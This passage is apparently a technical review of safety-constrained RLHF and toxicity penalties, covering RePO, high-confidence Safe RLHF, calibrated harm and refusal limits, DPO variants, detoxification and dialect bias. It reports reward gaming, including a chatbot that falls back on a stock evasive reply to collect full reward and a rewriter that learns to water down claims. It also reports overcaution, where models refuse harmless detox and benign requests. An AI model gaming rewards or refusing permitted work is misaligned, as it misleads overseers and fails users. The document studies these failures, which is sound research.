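A limit on average cost can hide unsafe answers because negative costs offset positive ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. For example, two answers with costs of −4 and +3 have an average cost of −0.5, which satisfies a limit of 0 although the second answer is unsafe. Counting only positive costs turns the −4 into 0, which raises the average to 1.5 and breaks the limit.

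Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces the cost c with max(c, 0). The cost model classifies each response in a batch as safe or unsafe. Safe responses contribute only their task advantage to the update, while unsafe responses contribute the combined advantage from Safe RLHF, with the penalty weight λ. After each batch, λ rises by a step size times the average of the positive costs, up to a fixed maximum.

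Under this rule, λ can never fall, because the average of the positive costs is never negative. For the same reason, no policy can get below a limit of zero, so the usual theory of multipliers doesn't apply. A policy with a KL penalty never gives a harmful response a probability of exactly zero, so in a long enough run λ would reach its maximum and act as a fixed weight on positive costs. The more lasting difference from Safe RLHF is that an answer with a cost of −10 gets no more reward than one with a cost of −1, so the policy gains nothing from unnecessary caution.

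Peng and colleagues first tested a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training it with a limit on average cost did not make it any safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method without reinforcement learning described at the end of this section.

| Starting model and method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe, according to the cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 |
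|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

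The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost of −6.92, far below zero, yet the cost model rates 23% of its responses unsafe. RePO produced the safest model from both starting points and did not lower the helpfulness score.

The Llama results are the fairer comparison because Peng and colleagues trained all three Llama models themselves but used published Alpaca models for Safe RLHF and SACPO. They used the same cost model for training and for rating the responses, which favours methods that exploit its errors. GPT-4 provides an independent check and also ranks RePO first, although it rates far fewer responses safe. It rated responses to a different set of prompts, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

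### What a statistical guarantee covers

A policy can also seem to meet a limit by luck, because the trainer estimates its average cost from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that limits the risk of releasing a model for this reason. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF, keeps some prompts out of training. The trained model answers these prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the software calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

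upper bound = sample mean + t × (sample standard deviation / √m)

Here m is the number of test prompts and t depends on δ, the accepted risk of a wrong approval. If the bound is at or below the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on the original model.

Suppose the standard deviation is 10, there are 4,000 test prompts and δ is 0.1, so t is about 1.28. The margin is 1.28 × 10/√4000, or about 0.20. With a limit of 0, a model with an average cost of −0.3 passes, but one with −0.1 fails. Training uses a stricter constraint to make a pass more likely, adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. This multiple is larger than in the final test because training checks the policy many times, and the policy could pass one of those checks by chance.

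With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure won't return a model whose true average cost is above the limit. This guarantee requires test prompts drawn independently from the same distribution as the prompts users will send. It also assumes the sample mean is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for thousands of prompts. If the costs lie in a known range, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without assuming normality.

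The probability describes the whole procedure of training and testing. It doesn't mean that 90% of the responses are safe, and very safe answers can still offset unsafe ones in the average. The guarantee also doesn't hold if users find new ways to phrase harmful requests, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. It depends entirely on the cost model, which they trained only on comparisons. They left out the safe-or-unsafe terms that give Safe RLHF's cost model a meaningful zero, so an average below zero needn't mean that most of the model's answers are safe.

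In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and δ = 0.1, every model passed the test and none broke the limit on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be about 4%. Chittepu and colleagues also trained Llama3.2-3B with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but the researchers ran each setting only once. GPT-4 rated their model more helpful than the Safe RLHF model on 55 of 100 other prompts and less helpful on 30. It rated their model more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29.

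*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that limits the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. This addresses safety compensation more directly than a tighter estimate of the average can.

### Separate limits on harm and refusals

A limit of −3 on a cost model's score has no everyday meaning. Han instead limits two rates: how often a model gives real help with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones. The experiments trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, with both limits set at 10%. The training data identify each prompt as harmful or harmless, and the reward is:

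reward on a harmful prompt = 1 − p_h − λ_h c(p_h)

reward on a harmless prompt = 0.65 p_f + 0.35 (1 − p_r) − λ_r c(p_r)

The scorer assigns probabilities p_h to harmful help, p_r to refusal and p_f to a useful answer. The calibration curve c, described earlier, maps raw scores to observed rates. After each training step, each multiplier changes by half the difference between its estimated rate and its limit, but stays between 0 and 10. For example, if the estimated harm rate is 23% and the limit is 10%, λ_h rises by 0.5 × (0.23 − 0.10) = 0.065.

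**Effect of scorer calibration.** A multiplier can settle between its bounds, fall to zero or rise to its maximum. It settles when the scorer's estimate equals the limit. If the scorer overstates the true rate by b, the true rate at that point is the limit minus b. Han's scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so a limit of 10% would have required a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible. λ_r therefore kept rising and reached 2.8 by the end of an 80-step run, although the model was refusing only about 2% of harmless requests. The rising λ_r pushed the policy away from refusing and largely cancelled the effect of the harm limit.

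To confirm the explanation, Han distorted the scores of Jev, the commercial judge, without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power 0.3 makes it larger, and both multipliers climbed to their maximum of 10. Cubing each probability makes it smaller, and λ_h returned to zero. Harm then averaged 12.2% on test prompts, no better than without a limit. Both results held in all three runs, which used different random seeds.

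The penalty and the rate estimates use calibrated scores, but the rest of the reward uses the raw scores. The calibration curve is a step function, so it maps some different raw scores to the same value. Applying it to the whole reward would erase differences that GRPO needs to rank the responses in a group.

**GRPO can cancel the multiplier.** Without calibration, the reward on a harmful prompt is 1 − (1 + λ_h)p_h. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the factor 1 + λ_h, so the multiplier has no effect. In three runs with ordinary GRPO and calibrated limits, λ_h rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm.

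One remedy is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. Another, from Constrained GRPO, is to standardise the base reward and the penalty separately, as GDPO does, and then apply the multiplier. The table shows the percentage of responses to 1,037 adversarial test prompts that were harmful, averaged over three runs. The untrained model's percentage was 17.1%.

| How the advantage is computed | No limits | Limits, raw scores | Limits, calibrated scores |
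|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise the total reward (ordinary GRPO) | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |
| Don't divide by the standard deviation | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Standardise each part separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

With separate standardisation, calibrated limits did better than ordinary GRPO without limits in every run. The refusal rate on 100 harmless test queries rose from 1.3% to 4.0%, and accuracy on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, barely changed. The gains were larger on HADES, a set of attacks that hide the harmful intent in images and that was not used in training or calibration. Harm there fell from 28.9% under ordinary GRPO to 12.8% with calibrated limits.

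Simply instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0% on the main test and 12.4% on HADES, about as well as the best trained version. But the instructed model also refused 25% of the harmless test queries. Training with two limits was therefore better mainly because the model refused fewer harmless requests.

With Jev as the scorer, harm limits of 20%, 10% and 5% led to harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on the test prompts. Under the 20% limit, the penalty weight λ_h was back at zero by step 53, and the result matched a run without limits. Under the 5% limit, λ_h was still rising when training ended because the estimated harm rate on the training prompts was still 9%.

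In the run with the 10% limit, λ_h peaked at about 2 and then fell to 1.42. Fixing λ_h at 2 gave a harm rate of 8.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the 7.6% with the limit. Fixing it at 1.42 gave 12.0%, no better than using no penalty. The final value of λ_h was therefore a poor guide to the weight needed for the whole run. A good weight also didn't transfer to another scorer. With the open model as scorer, fixing λ_h at 2 gave a harm rate of 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for calibrated limits in a comparable run.

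These harm rates depend on the judge. In one run, a text-only judge rated 7.1% of the calibrated model's responses harmful, while a judge that could also see the images rated 12.6% harmful. Both judges rated the calibrated model much less harmful than one trained with uncalibrated limits. The limits apply to the scorer's estimates on training prompts, which Han had selected because the untrained model answered them harmfully only some of the time, so a 10% limit in training does not guarantee a 10% harm rate on other prompts. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model that already met the limit, the calibrated multipliers stayed inactive, while uncalibrated limits raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%.

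### The same trade-off without sampling

All these methods sample new responses throughout training, which is slow. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids this by learning from a fixed set of response pairs. Solving the KL formula for the reward gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z. In the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters, and Z cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. If y₁ is the better response and y₂ the worse one, the loss for the pair is:

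loss = −log σ(u), where u = β log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)]

Reducing this loss makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. This training needs no scorer, but it also gives the policy no feedback on the responses it would now write. If the policy produces a new kind of harmful answer and the scorer detects it, a policy gradient lowers the probability of that kind of answer, whereas DPO can correct only problems already shown in the pairs.

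Liu, Zheng and Sun extend DPO to handle a limit on average cost, in a method called C-DPO. For a given penalty weight λ, they compute the reward minus the weighted cost, r − λc, for both responses in each pair, label the higher-scoring response as better, and train with DPO on the new labels. They then measure the new policy's average cost, adjust λ and repeat. C-DPO still needs a reward model, a cost model and some sampling, but only between training runs.

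In an experiment that trained Llama-2-7B with a cost limit of 0 and evaluated it on 2,000 prompts, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 6.16 and an average cost of 12.45. C-DPO with λ = 0.4 met the limit with a cost of −0.58 and kept much of the helpfulness, with a reward of 4.26. With λ = 1, the reward was 2.90 and the cost −9.47. The model from the first round of Safe RLHF had a reward of 0.39 and a cost of −11.64, but it was built on an older Llama model, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

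Safety compensation is a serious concern here too. At λ = 0.4, the standard deviation of the cost was 16.70, nearly 30 times the distance between the average cost and zero. If costs were spread roughly evenly around their average, almost half of the responses would be unsafe.

**Using safety labels directly.** SafeDPO needs no cost model, only a label of safe or unsafe for each response. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives it from a reward that subtracts a fixed penalty m from every unsafe response. If m is larger than any difference in helpfulness, safe responses always get a higher reward than unsafe ones. SafeDPO therefore swaps a pair's preference labels when the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe. It drops pairs of two unsafe responses, since an ideal policy would write neither. When one response is safe and the other unsafe, the loss becomes −log σ(u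 − m). A moderate m keeps training stable. With m = 2, a policy that hasn't yet changed has a loss of 2.13 on such a pair, compared with 0.69 without m, so training separates the two responses more strongly.

Dropping pairs has a drawback similar to that of uniform groups in GRPO. If the dataset contains only unsafe responses to a prompt, SafeDPO provides no training signal from that prompt, although the policy may need the most correction there.

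*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes BFPO, which instead gives each pair of responses a target for the gap between them. The target is proportional to 1.5s₁ − 0.5s₂ − a, where y₁ is the more helpful response, y₂ is the other, and s₁ and s₂ are 1 if the matching response is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. With a = 0.5, this expression is 1 if only y₁ is safe, 0.5 if both are safe and −1 if only y₂ is safe. If both are unsafe, it is −0.5, so BFPO learns to favour the less helpful response, whereas SafeDPO discards the pair.

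Developers can instead set a minimum for helpfulness and train the policy to reduce harm. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) does this with stored comparisons, requiring the policy to achieve 70% of the estimated possible gain in helpfulness. The developer still chooses that percentage without an outside standard.

Adding more safety examples to ordinary DPO is a poor substitute for these methods. Tan and colleagues mixed growing amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples and found that safety fluctuated while general ability declined. Llama3-8B gave safe responses to 77.5% of harmful requests from real users after DPO with 60,000 safety examples, compared with 90.2% after training on 14,000 selected examples with a modified loss.

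Peng and colleagues provide the best direct comparison with policy gradients. Their baseline without reinforcement learning, SACPO, uses DPO to train for helpfulness and safety one after the other. On Llama3.2-3B, SACPO produced a much more helpful model than Safe RLHF, but the cost model rated only 53.7% of its responses safe, against 76.7% for Safe RLHF. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model again rated Safe RLHF safer, while GPT-4 favoured SACPO. RePO, which samples during training, was safer than SACPO in all four tests, although SACPO was more helpful on Llama.

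## Toxicity penalties and their effect on fluency, meaning and dialect

A penalty lowers the harm score of a policy's responses but does not determine how the wording changes. A policy can avoid an insult by making the same criticism politely, but it can also change the subject, drop the criticism or use stock phrases. These side effects are easy to see with toxicity because it depends heavily on wording. Researchers have penalised toxicity in three tasks: continuing a text, replying in a conversation and rewriting an abusive message.

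### Continuing a text

The early experiments used GPT-2, a model from 2019 that continues whatever text it receives. The reward had no task term, so only the KL penalty protected the quality of the writing. To check fluency, researchers usually measured perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here n is the number of tokens, and p usually comes from a second, larger language model. A perplexity of 10 means that this model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity usually indicates fluent text, but dull and repetitive text is also predictable, so it has low perplexity too.

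Faal and Schmitt trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, using PPO. The reward was their scorer's output, positive for harmless text and negative for toxic text, minus β log(π/π₀). As a baseline they used the reward for the continuation the policy produces by always picking the most likely token, which avoids training a value model. They adjusted β during training to keep the divergence from the starting model near 18 nats (units of the natural logarithm). This is a loose constraint for a 20-token continuation, because a typical continuation can become e¹⁸, or about 66 million, times as likely as before, a factor of about 2.5 per token.

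They tested the policy on 4,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 20 continuations for each. Perspective API, which had not supplied the training reward, scored the continuations for toxicity. The chance that at least one of the 20 was toxic fell from 70% to 4% after toxic openings, and from 23% to 0.5% after harmless ones.

Faal and Schmitt designed their scorer to separate mentions of identity from abuse, so they also tested openings from Wikipedia about people of different genders, ethnic groups and religions. Toxicity fell for every group. The chance of a toxic continuation dropped from 45% to 1.8% for African Americans and from 37% to 3.4% for Asian Americans, the highest figure after training. Perplexity stayed level or fell for the ethnic groups but rose from 71 to 95 for religion. Faal and Schmitt did not train a second policy with an ordinary toxicity scorer, so the results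 can't show how much the identity-aware design contributed. They also don't show whether the policy kept writing about the group in the opening or moved to a safer topic.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) replaces the policy gradient with a simpler procedure. The current model writes continuations, and Quark sorts all the samples collected so far into five equal groups by reward. It puts a marker for the group in front of each sample and trains the model to predict the text that follows, with a KL penalty. The model thus learns to associate each marker with text of that reward level. To generate new text, Quark supplies the marker for the highest-reward group.

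The researchers trained GPT-2 large this way, with Perspective API as the reward, and compared it with PPO and with two methods that use no reward. DAPT trains the model further on non-toxic text. DExperts adjusts each token's probability using two other models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. "Distinct word pairs" is the number of different pairs of adjacent words divided by the length of the text.

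| Method | At least one of 25 continuations toxic | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, untrained | 52.0% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| DAPT | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.80 |

The two reward methods, PPO and Quark, reduced toxicity much more than the other two methods and did far less damage to fluency. Perspective API supplied both the reward and the test score, which favours PPO and Quark, but human raters confirmed part of the result. They judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. They saw no overall difference in toxicity between Quark and PPO on these prompts, judging each less toxic in 12% of comparisons, but they rated Quark's text more fluent more often than PPO's (28% against 18%).

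Lu and colleagues also trained a version only on the best-scoring group. Its chance of a toxic continuation fell from 3.5% to 1.4% on the validation prompts. But perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the figure for distinct word pairs fell by nearly half, from 0.79 to 0.43, so the text had become very repetitive. A stronger KL penalty improved fluency but slightly increased toxicity.

**Scoring each sentence.** A single score for a whole text doesn't show where the insult is. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, scored the text again after every sentence and rewarded the change:

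reward for sentence j = T(sentences 1 to j−1) − T(sentences 1 to j)

Suppose the reward for each sentence is the amount by which it lowers T, the text's toxicity score from Perspective API. If T is 0 before the text begins, 0.05 after one sentence, 0.60 after two and 0.50 after three, the rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.10. Most of the penalty falls on the second sentence, which contains an insult. The third sentence earns a small positive reward only because its harmless text dilutes the score.

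Adding up the rewards cancels the intermediate scores and leaves T(nothing) − T(whole text). The usual reward, 1 − T(whole text), differs from this only by a constant. The two schemes therefore rank complete texts identically, and any difference in results comes from giving the policy earlier and more precise feedback about which sentence raised the toxicity score.

That difference was substantial. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large with PPO under both schemes, in three runs each. The highest toxicity among four continuations averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one score per text and 0.081 with sentence scores. Perplexity was 9.6 before training, 11.8 with one score and 9.8 with sentence scores. Variety hardly changed. The price is more calls to the scorer for each text. (These toxicity figures are not comparable with Quark's, because the highest of 25 continuations is bound to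 be more toxic than the highest of four.)

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 had no request to fulfil, so a harmless continuation on another subject was just as acceptable as one that stayed on topic. A chat model also has to be useful, and the safety rewards described in earlier sections cover many harms besides toxicity.

### Replying in a conversation

A reply such as "Yes, I completely agree" is toxic only in some contexts. *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser, 2024) therefore introduces ToxDialogDefender, which scores a reply's toxicity using the conversation as well as the reply itself. It classified 87% of test replies correctly.

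The reward combined three scorers in two stages. Perspective API and a classifier trained to detect implied hate speech first classified the reply without its context. If their combined result was "not toxic", ToxDialogDefender then classified the reply in context. The reward was −1 if either stage classified the reply as toxic and +1 otherwise. The policy, a BlenderBot chatbot with 90 million parameters, was trained with PPO and a KL penalty.

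To find prompts that elicit toxic replies, the researchers gave the chatbot 1.5 million comments from a political board on the forum 4chan. About 14% of them drew a toxic reply, even after some supervised safety training. The reinforcement learning then used a mix of comments that elicited toxic replies and harmless comments.

| Training | Toxic replies | Coherence (DEAM) | Grammar and focus (GRUEN) |
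|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.9% | 0.988 | 0.816 |
| Likeliest reply, 20% provoking prompts | 10.9% | 0.990 | 0.825 |
| Random sampling, 20% provoking prompts | 4.9% | 0.991 | 0.839 |
| Likeliest reply, 50% provoking prompts | 5.9% | 0.991 | 0.847 |

Random sampling did better than always taking the most likely reply, probably because it let the policy try a wider range. The starting rate of 24% reflects the hostile prompts and would be much too high an estimate for ordinary conversation.

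Both quality scores rose slightly, but they are automatic measures, and the table gives medians. DEAM estimates whether a conversation is coherent. GRUEN checks grammar, repetition within the reply and whether the text stays on topic. Neither compares replies to different prompts, so both can miss a policy that gives many users the same reply. The policy improved most in the first 10 to 20 epochs of training. After that, it increasingly ignored the user's message and repeated a stock reply: "I'm not sure what you're talking about. What do you mean by … ?"

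This reply is polite, grammatical and plausible after almost any message, so it can score well on both measures, and it earns the full reward of +1 like any other harmless reply. The experiment shows that a toxicity reward can make a small chatbot much less abusive. But Villate-Castillo and colleagues report no human ratings and no measure of variety across replies, so it is unclear whether the chatbot remained worth talking to.

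### Rewriting an abusive message

In rewriting, the policy receives an abusive sentence and has to make it civil while keeping the writer's point. The original is available for comparison, so the reward can include a term for meaning. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, used

reward = λ NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o)

where s is the original and o is the rewrite. NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the rewrite is harmless. For Sim, a separate network turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, designed so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two:

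Sim(s, o) = e(s) · e(o) / (|e(s)| |e(o)|)

An exact copy scores 1. Note that λ multiplies the safety term's reward here, so a higher λ gives more weight to civility.

Instruction-tuned models often refuse to clean up abusive sentences because they mistake the task for a request to write insults. Llama3.1-8B refused 278 of 671 test sentences before training. Yu and colleagues therefore began with supervised training on about 2,000 pairs of abusive sentences and human rewrites, after discarding pairs whose similarity was below 0.5. They then ran GRPO with λ = 5 and four rewrites per sentence. A model trained with GRPO alone still refused 99 sentences.

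The test used a different toxicity classifier and a different embedding network from the reward, plus a classifier that marks each rewrite as grammatically acceptable (1) or not (0). The joint score is the average of the product:

joint score = average of (non-toxic × similarity × fluent)

| System | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluent | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 65.4 |
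| ParaDetox | 90.3 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 67.8 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.4 | 59.2 | 97.6 | 54.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, supervised only | 86.1 | 83.1 | 93.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, supervised and GRPO | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised only | 90.3 | 83.1 | 90.2 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised and GRPO | 93.7 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 68.3 |

ParaDetox and DetoxLLM are earlier systems trained on pairs. DetoxLLM learned from rewrites by ChatGPT, which tends to rephrase whole sentences, and this probably explains DetoxLLM's low similarity. The supervised-only models used all the available pairs, about five times as many as the GRPO models used.

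GRPO raised the share of harmless rewrites by 10 points for Llama with almost no loss of similarity. Fluency fell by about 5 points, and the reward had no fluency term that could have prevented this. The lead over ParaDetox depends on the value of λ. With λ set to 1, 3 or 7, the Llama model's joint score was between 67.2 and 67.5, just below ParaDetox's. The evidence for GRPO is stronger on two datasets that the models had not seen in training, where Llama with GRPO scored 51.3 and 72.7, against 44.5 and 68.7 with supervised training alone. On the harder of the two, which contains usernames, web links and emojis, 29% of its rewrites were still toxic.

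*ToxiCleanse RL*, an entry in a 2024 competition, had no reward term for preserving meaning. Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy (2024), in *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human rewrites and then ran PPO with a KL penalty for moving away from that model. The reward was a toxicity classifier's raw score for "non-toxic", which might be +3.5 for a harmless sentence and −2.8 for an abusive one. This score has no upper limit, so the policy can keep increasing its reward on sentences that are already harmless.

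The gains were small. In English, the share of harmless rewrites rose from 79.6% to 80.8% and similarity from 0.875 to 0.89. In Russian, similarity rose from 0.77 to 0.79 and the share of harmless rewrites stayed at 80%. The reward had no similarity term, so the KL penalty probably preserved similarity by holding the policy close to a model that had already learned to keep the meaning. Najafi and colleagues suggest adding a similarity term in future work.

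Even a perfect rewriter would remove only part of the harm, because it can make a hateful message polite without changing its hateful point, and a moderator may then overlook it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend human oversight. They also found that their model handles implied abuse poorly because their training data contained few examples of it.

### How a good score can hide a lost point

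Suppose a resident writes, "This daft parking charge will ruin the small shops on Mill Street." The policy produces four rewrites, one of which is a copy. The scores below are invented, and the rewards follow Yu and colleagues' formula.

| Rewrite | Non-toxic | Similarity | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 5 | GRPO advantage, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 5.50 | −1.47 |
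| "This unwise parking charge will ruin the small shops on Mill Street." | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.88 | 5.68 | −0.02 |
| "This parking charge may affect the small shops on Mill Street." | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.89 | 5.85 | +1.35 |
| "There is a parking charge on Mill Street." | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.74 | 5.70 | +0.14 |

The "unwise" version is the best rewrite because it removes the rude word and keeps the complaint, but no value of λ gives it the highest reward. The copy gets a higher reward when λ is below 1.4, because the scorer gives "daft" a low toxicity score. Once λ is above 0.75, the softened version also gets a higher reward than the "unwise" one, because "may affect" is milder than "will ruin" and changes few words. Above 4.5, even the version with no complaint gets a higher reward than the "unwise" one. With λ = 5, GRPO mostly trains the policy to soften claims.

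A fluency term wouldn't help, because all four sentences are grammatical. The joint score wouldn't help either. If its classifier labels all four as non-toxic, the score equals the similarity, and the copy scores highest.

In practice, rewrites fail both by staying harmful and by losing the original meaning. T5, an older and smaller model trained on the same human rewrites, reached a similarity of 86.5 on the harder unseen dataset but made only 37% of the sentences harmless, so it must have left many of them nearly unchanged. Human rewriters can also lose the meaning. In one pair that Yu and colleagues gave to untrained models as an example, the original is a complaint that the Catholic Church welcomes unrepentant rapists more readily than married gay people, and the rewrite is "The church is full of unrighteous people". The rewrite is still an accusation, but it omits the comparison and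 any mention of gay people.

### Dialect and talk about minority groups

Toxicity scorers tend to overrate harmless text in African American English and harmless mentions of minorities, as the section on scorers explained. Two studies from 2021 measured the effects of detoxification that relies on such scorers. Neither used policy gradients, but there is a close mathematical link, because ideal reward training is equivalent to filtering the model's output. If a filter draws responses from the starting model and keeps each one with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, the responses it keeps have exactly the distribution that the KL formula gives for a fully trained policy.

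A modest scoring error can have a large effect. Suppose 10% of the starting model's replies are in African American English, the reward is 1 minus toxicity, and β is 0.1. If the scorer overstates the toxicity of those replies by 0.2, the weight of each is multiplied by exp(−2), or about 0.135. Their share of the output falls from 10% to 1.5%, even though none of them is more toxic than the rest.

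Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods to GPT-2: further training on harmless text, output filtering and two ways of steering the choice of each token. They then measured the perplexity of tweets under the detoxified models. High perplexity here means that the detoxified model predicts human-written text poorly, whereas the fluency test above uses another model to score the policy's own text.

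One steering method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in mainstream English but multiplied it by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity on African American English was about three times its perplexity on the same tweets in mainstream English. At the strongest setting of another method, GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with the original GPT-2's. The detoxified models did worse on African American English in topic, fluency and style, and were especially likely to change the subject.

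*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found similar losses in a model with 1.4 billion parameters after documents with high toxicity scores were removed from its training data. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well. Filtering worsened its predictions more for the sentences about women than for those about men, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in mainstream English.

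Human raters also judged most of the outputs that still had a toxicity score above 0.75 after strong detoxification to be harmless. Among the most heavily filtered model's outputs with a score above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". In reward training, a policy soon stops producing obvious insults. If the remaining high scores are mostly errors, further training mainly teaches the policy to avoid harmless subjects. Developers should therefore have people read the highest-scoring outputs late in training before pushing the toxicity score lower.

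Reward models have largely replaced toxicity classifiers, and Mire and colleagues found more recently that these models steer conversations towards mainstream English even when the prompt is in African American Language. That experiment used rule-converted text and tested only the reward models, so it doesn't measure how far a trained policy would drift. It is also unclear what the policy should do, since some speakers may not want a chatbot to imitate their dialect. Mire and colleagues leave that question to future work with the communities concerned.

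### What perplexity and similarity can detect

Perplexity detects broken text and, as in Xu and colleagues' tests, severe loss of a dialect. It can easily miss a topic that a model has almost stopped writing about. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter keeps every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) can't rise by more than

−ln(ε) / n

for a text of n tokens. Suppose a filter rejects 99% of the texts that mention a small minority and accepts all others. The model now produces such texts about 100 times less often. For a text of 100 tokens, however, the loss per token rises by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046, which raises perplexity by less than 5%. Because ideal reward training is equivalent to a filter, the same bound applies to it, with ε = exp(−(r_max − r_min)/β), where r_min is the lowest possible reward.

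Rating the policy's outputs doesn't reveal missing topics either, because raters can judge only what the policy has written. In Welbl and colleagues' study, raters found differences of at most 4 percentage points in grammar, comprehensibility and consistency between the detoxified models and the original. Counting how often a policy mentions each group before and after training would be a more direct test.

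Toxicity scores can also mislead about how a trained model responds to different dialects. When Welbl and colleagues prompted the most heavily filtered model with tweets, Perspective API still flagged toxic continuations for 22% of prompts in African American English, compared with 14% in mainstream English. Human raters saw no such gap. Their average toxicity ratings were 0.02 for African American English and 0.04 for mainstream English, though they rated only 100 samples for each model and dialect.

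Embedding similarity is good at detecting a rewrite on an entirely different subject, but much less reliable for small changes that matter, such as "will ruin" becoming "may affect". Llama with GRPO scored 5 points higher on similarity than human rewrites, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it preserves meaning better than people do. That may be partly true, given pairs like the one about the church, but people also rephrase more freely, which can lower their similarity scores even when they keep the point.

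In the 2024 competition, *ToxiCleanse RL* received almost the same automatic joint score in English (0.504) and Russian (0.508), but human evaluators gave it 0.89 in English and 0.70 in Russian. The raters differed between languages and saw only 100 texts in each, so the gap may partly reflect their standards. Even so, a developer who relied on the automatic score would have seen no sign of a weakness in Russian.

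Sentence-level scoring has the clearest support of the remedies tested so far, because Wu and colleagues changed only the timing of the reward and both reduced toxicity and improved fluency. Removing dissimilar training pairs had a smaller effect, raising Yu and colleagues' joint score from 67.6 to 69.6. Neither remedy specifically penalises the model for leaving out a point.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests how a reward could do so. Annotators marked irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information separately in long answers to factual questions, and the researchers trained a scorer for each. The policy trained on all three did better on every type of error than one trained on overall preferences. In rewriting, a similar scorer could check whether the new text keeps each claim at its original strength, which would penalise both the softened complaint about Mill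 Street and the sentence that omits it. But the three scorers' rewards conflicted during training, so a developer who added a completeness term would still have to weigh it against civility.

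## Penalties for revealing private information

A language model can reveal private information in three ways. It can recite training data, such as a phone number from an old web page. It can disclose a detail from the conversation or the user's files, for instance by mentioning a colleague's illness in an email to a client. And when it edits a text, it can leave in clues that identify the author. Each harm needs its own scorer. Comparing responses with the training data would detect the phone number but not the illness, which the model never saw in training. Checking responses against a list of the user's secrets would detect the illness but could miss the clues, because readers can identify an author from a text that contains no name or address.

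### Reciting training data

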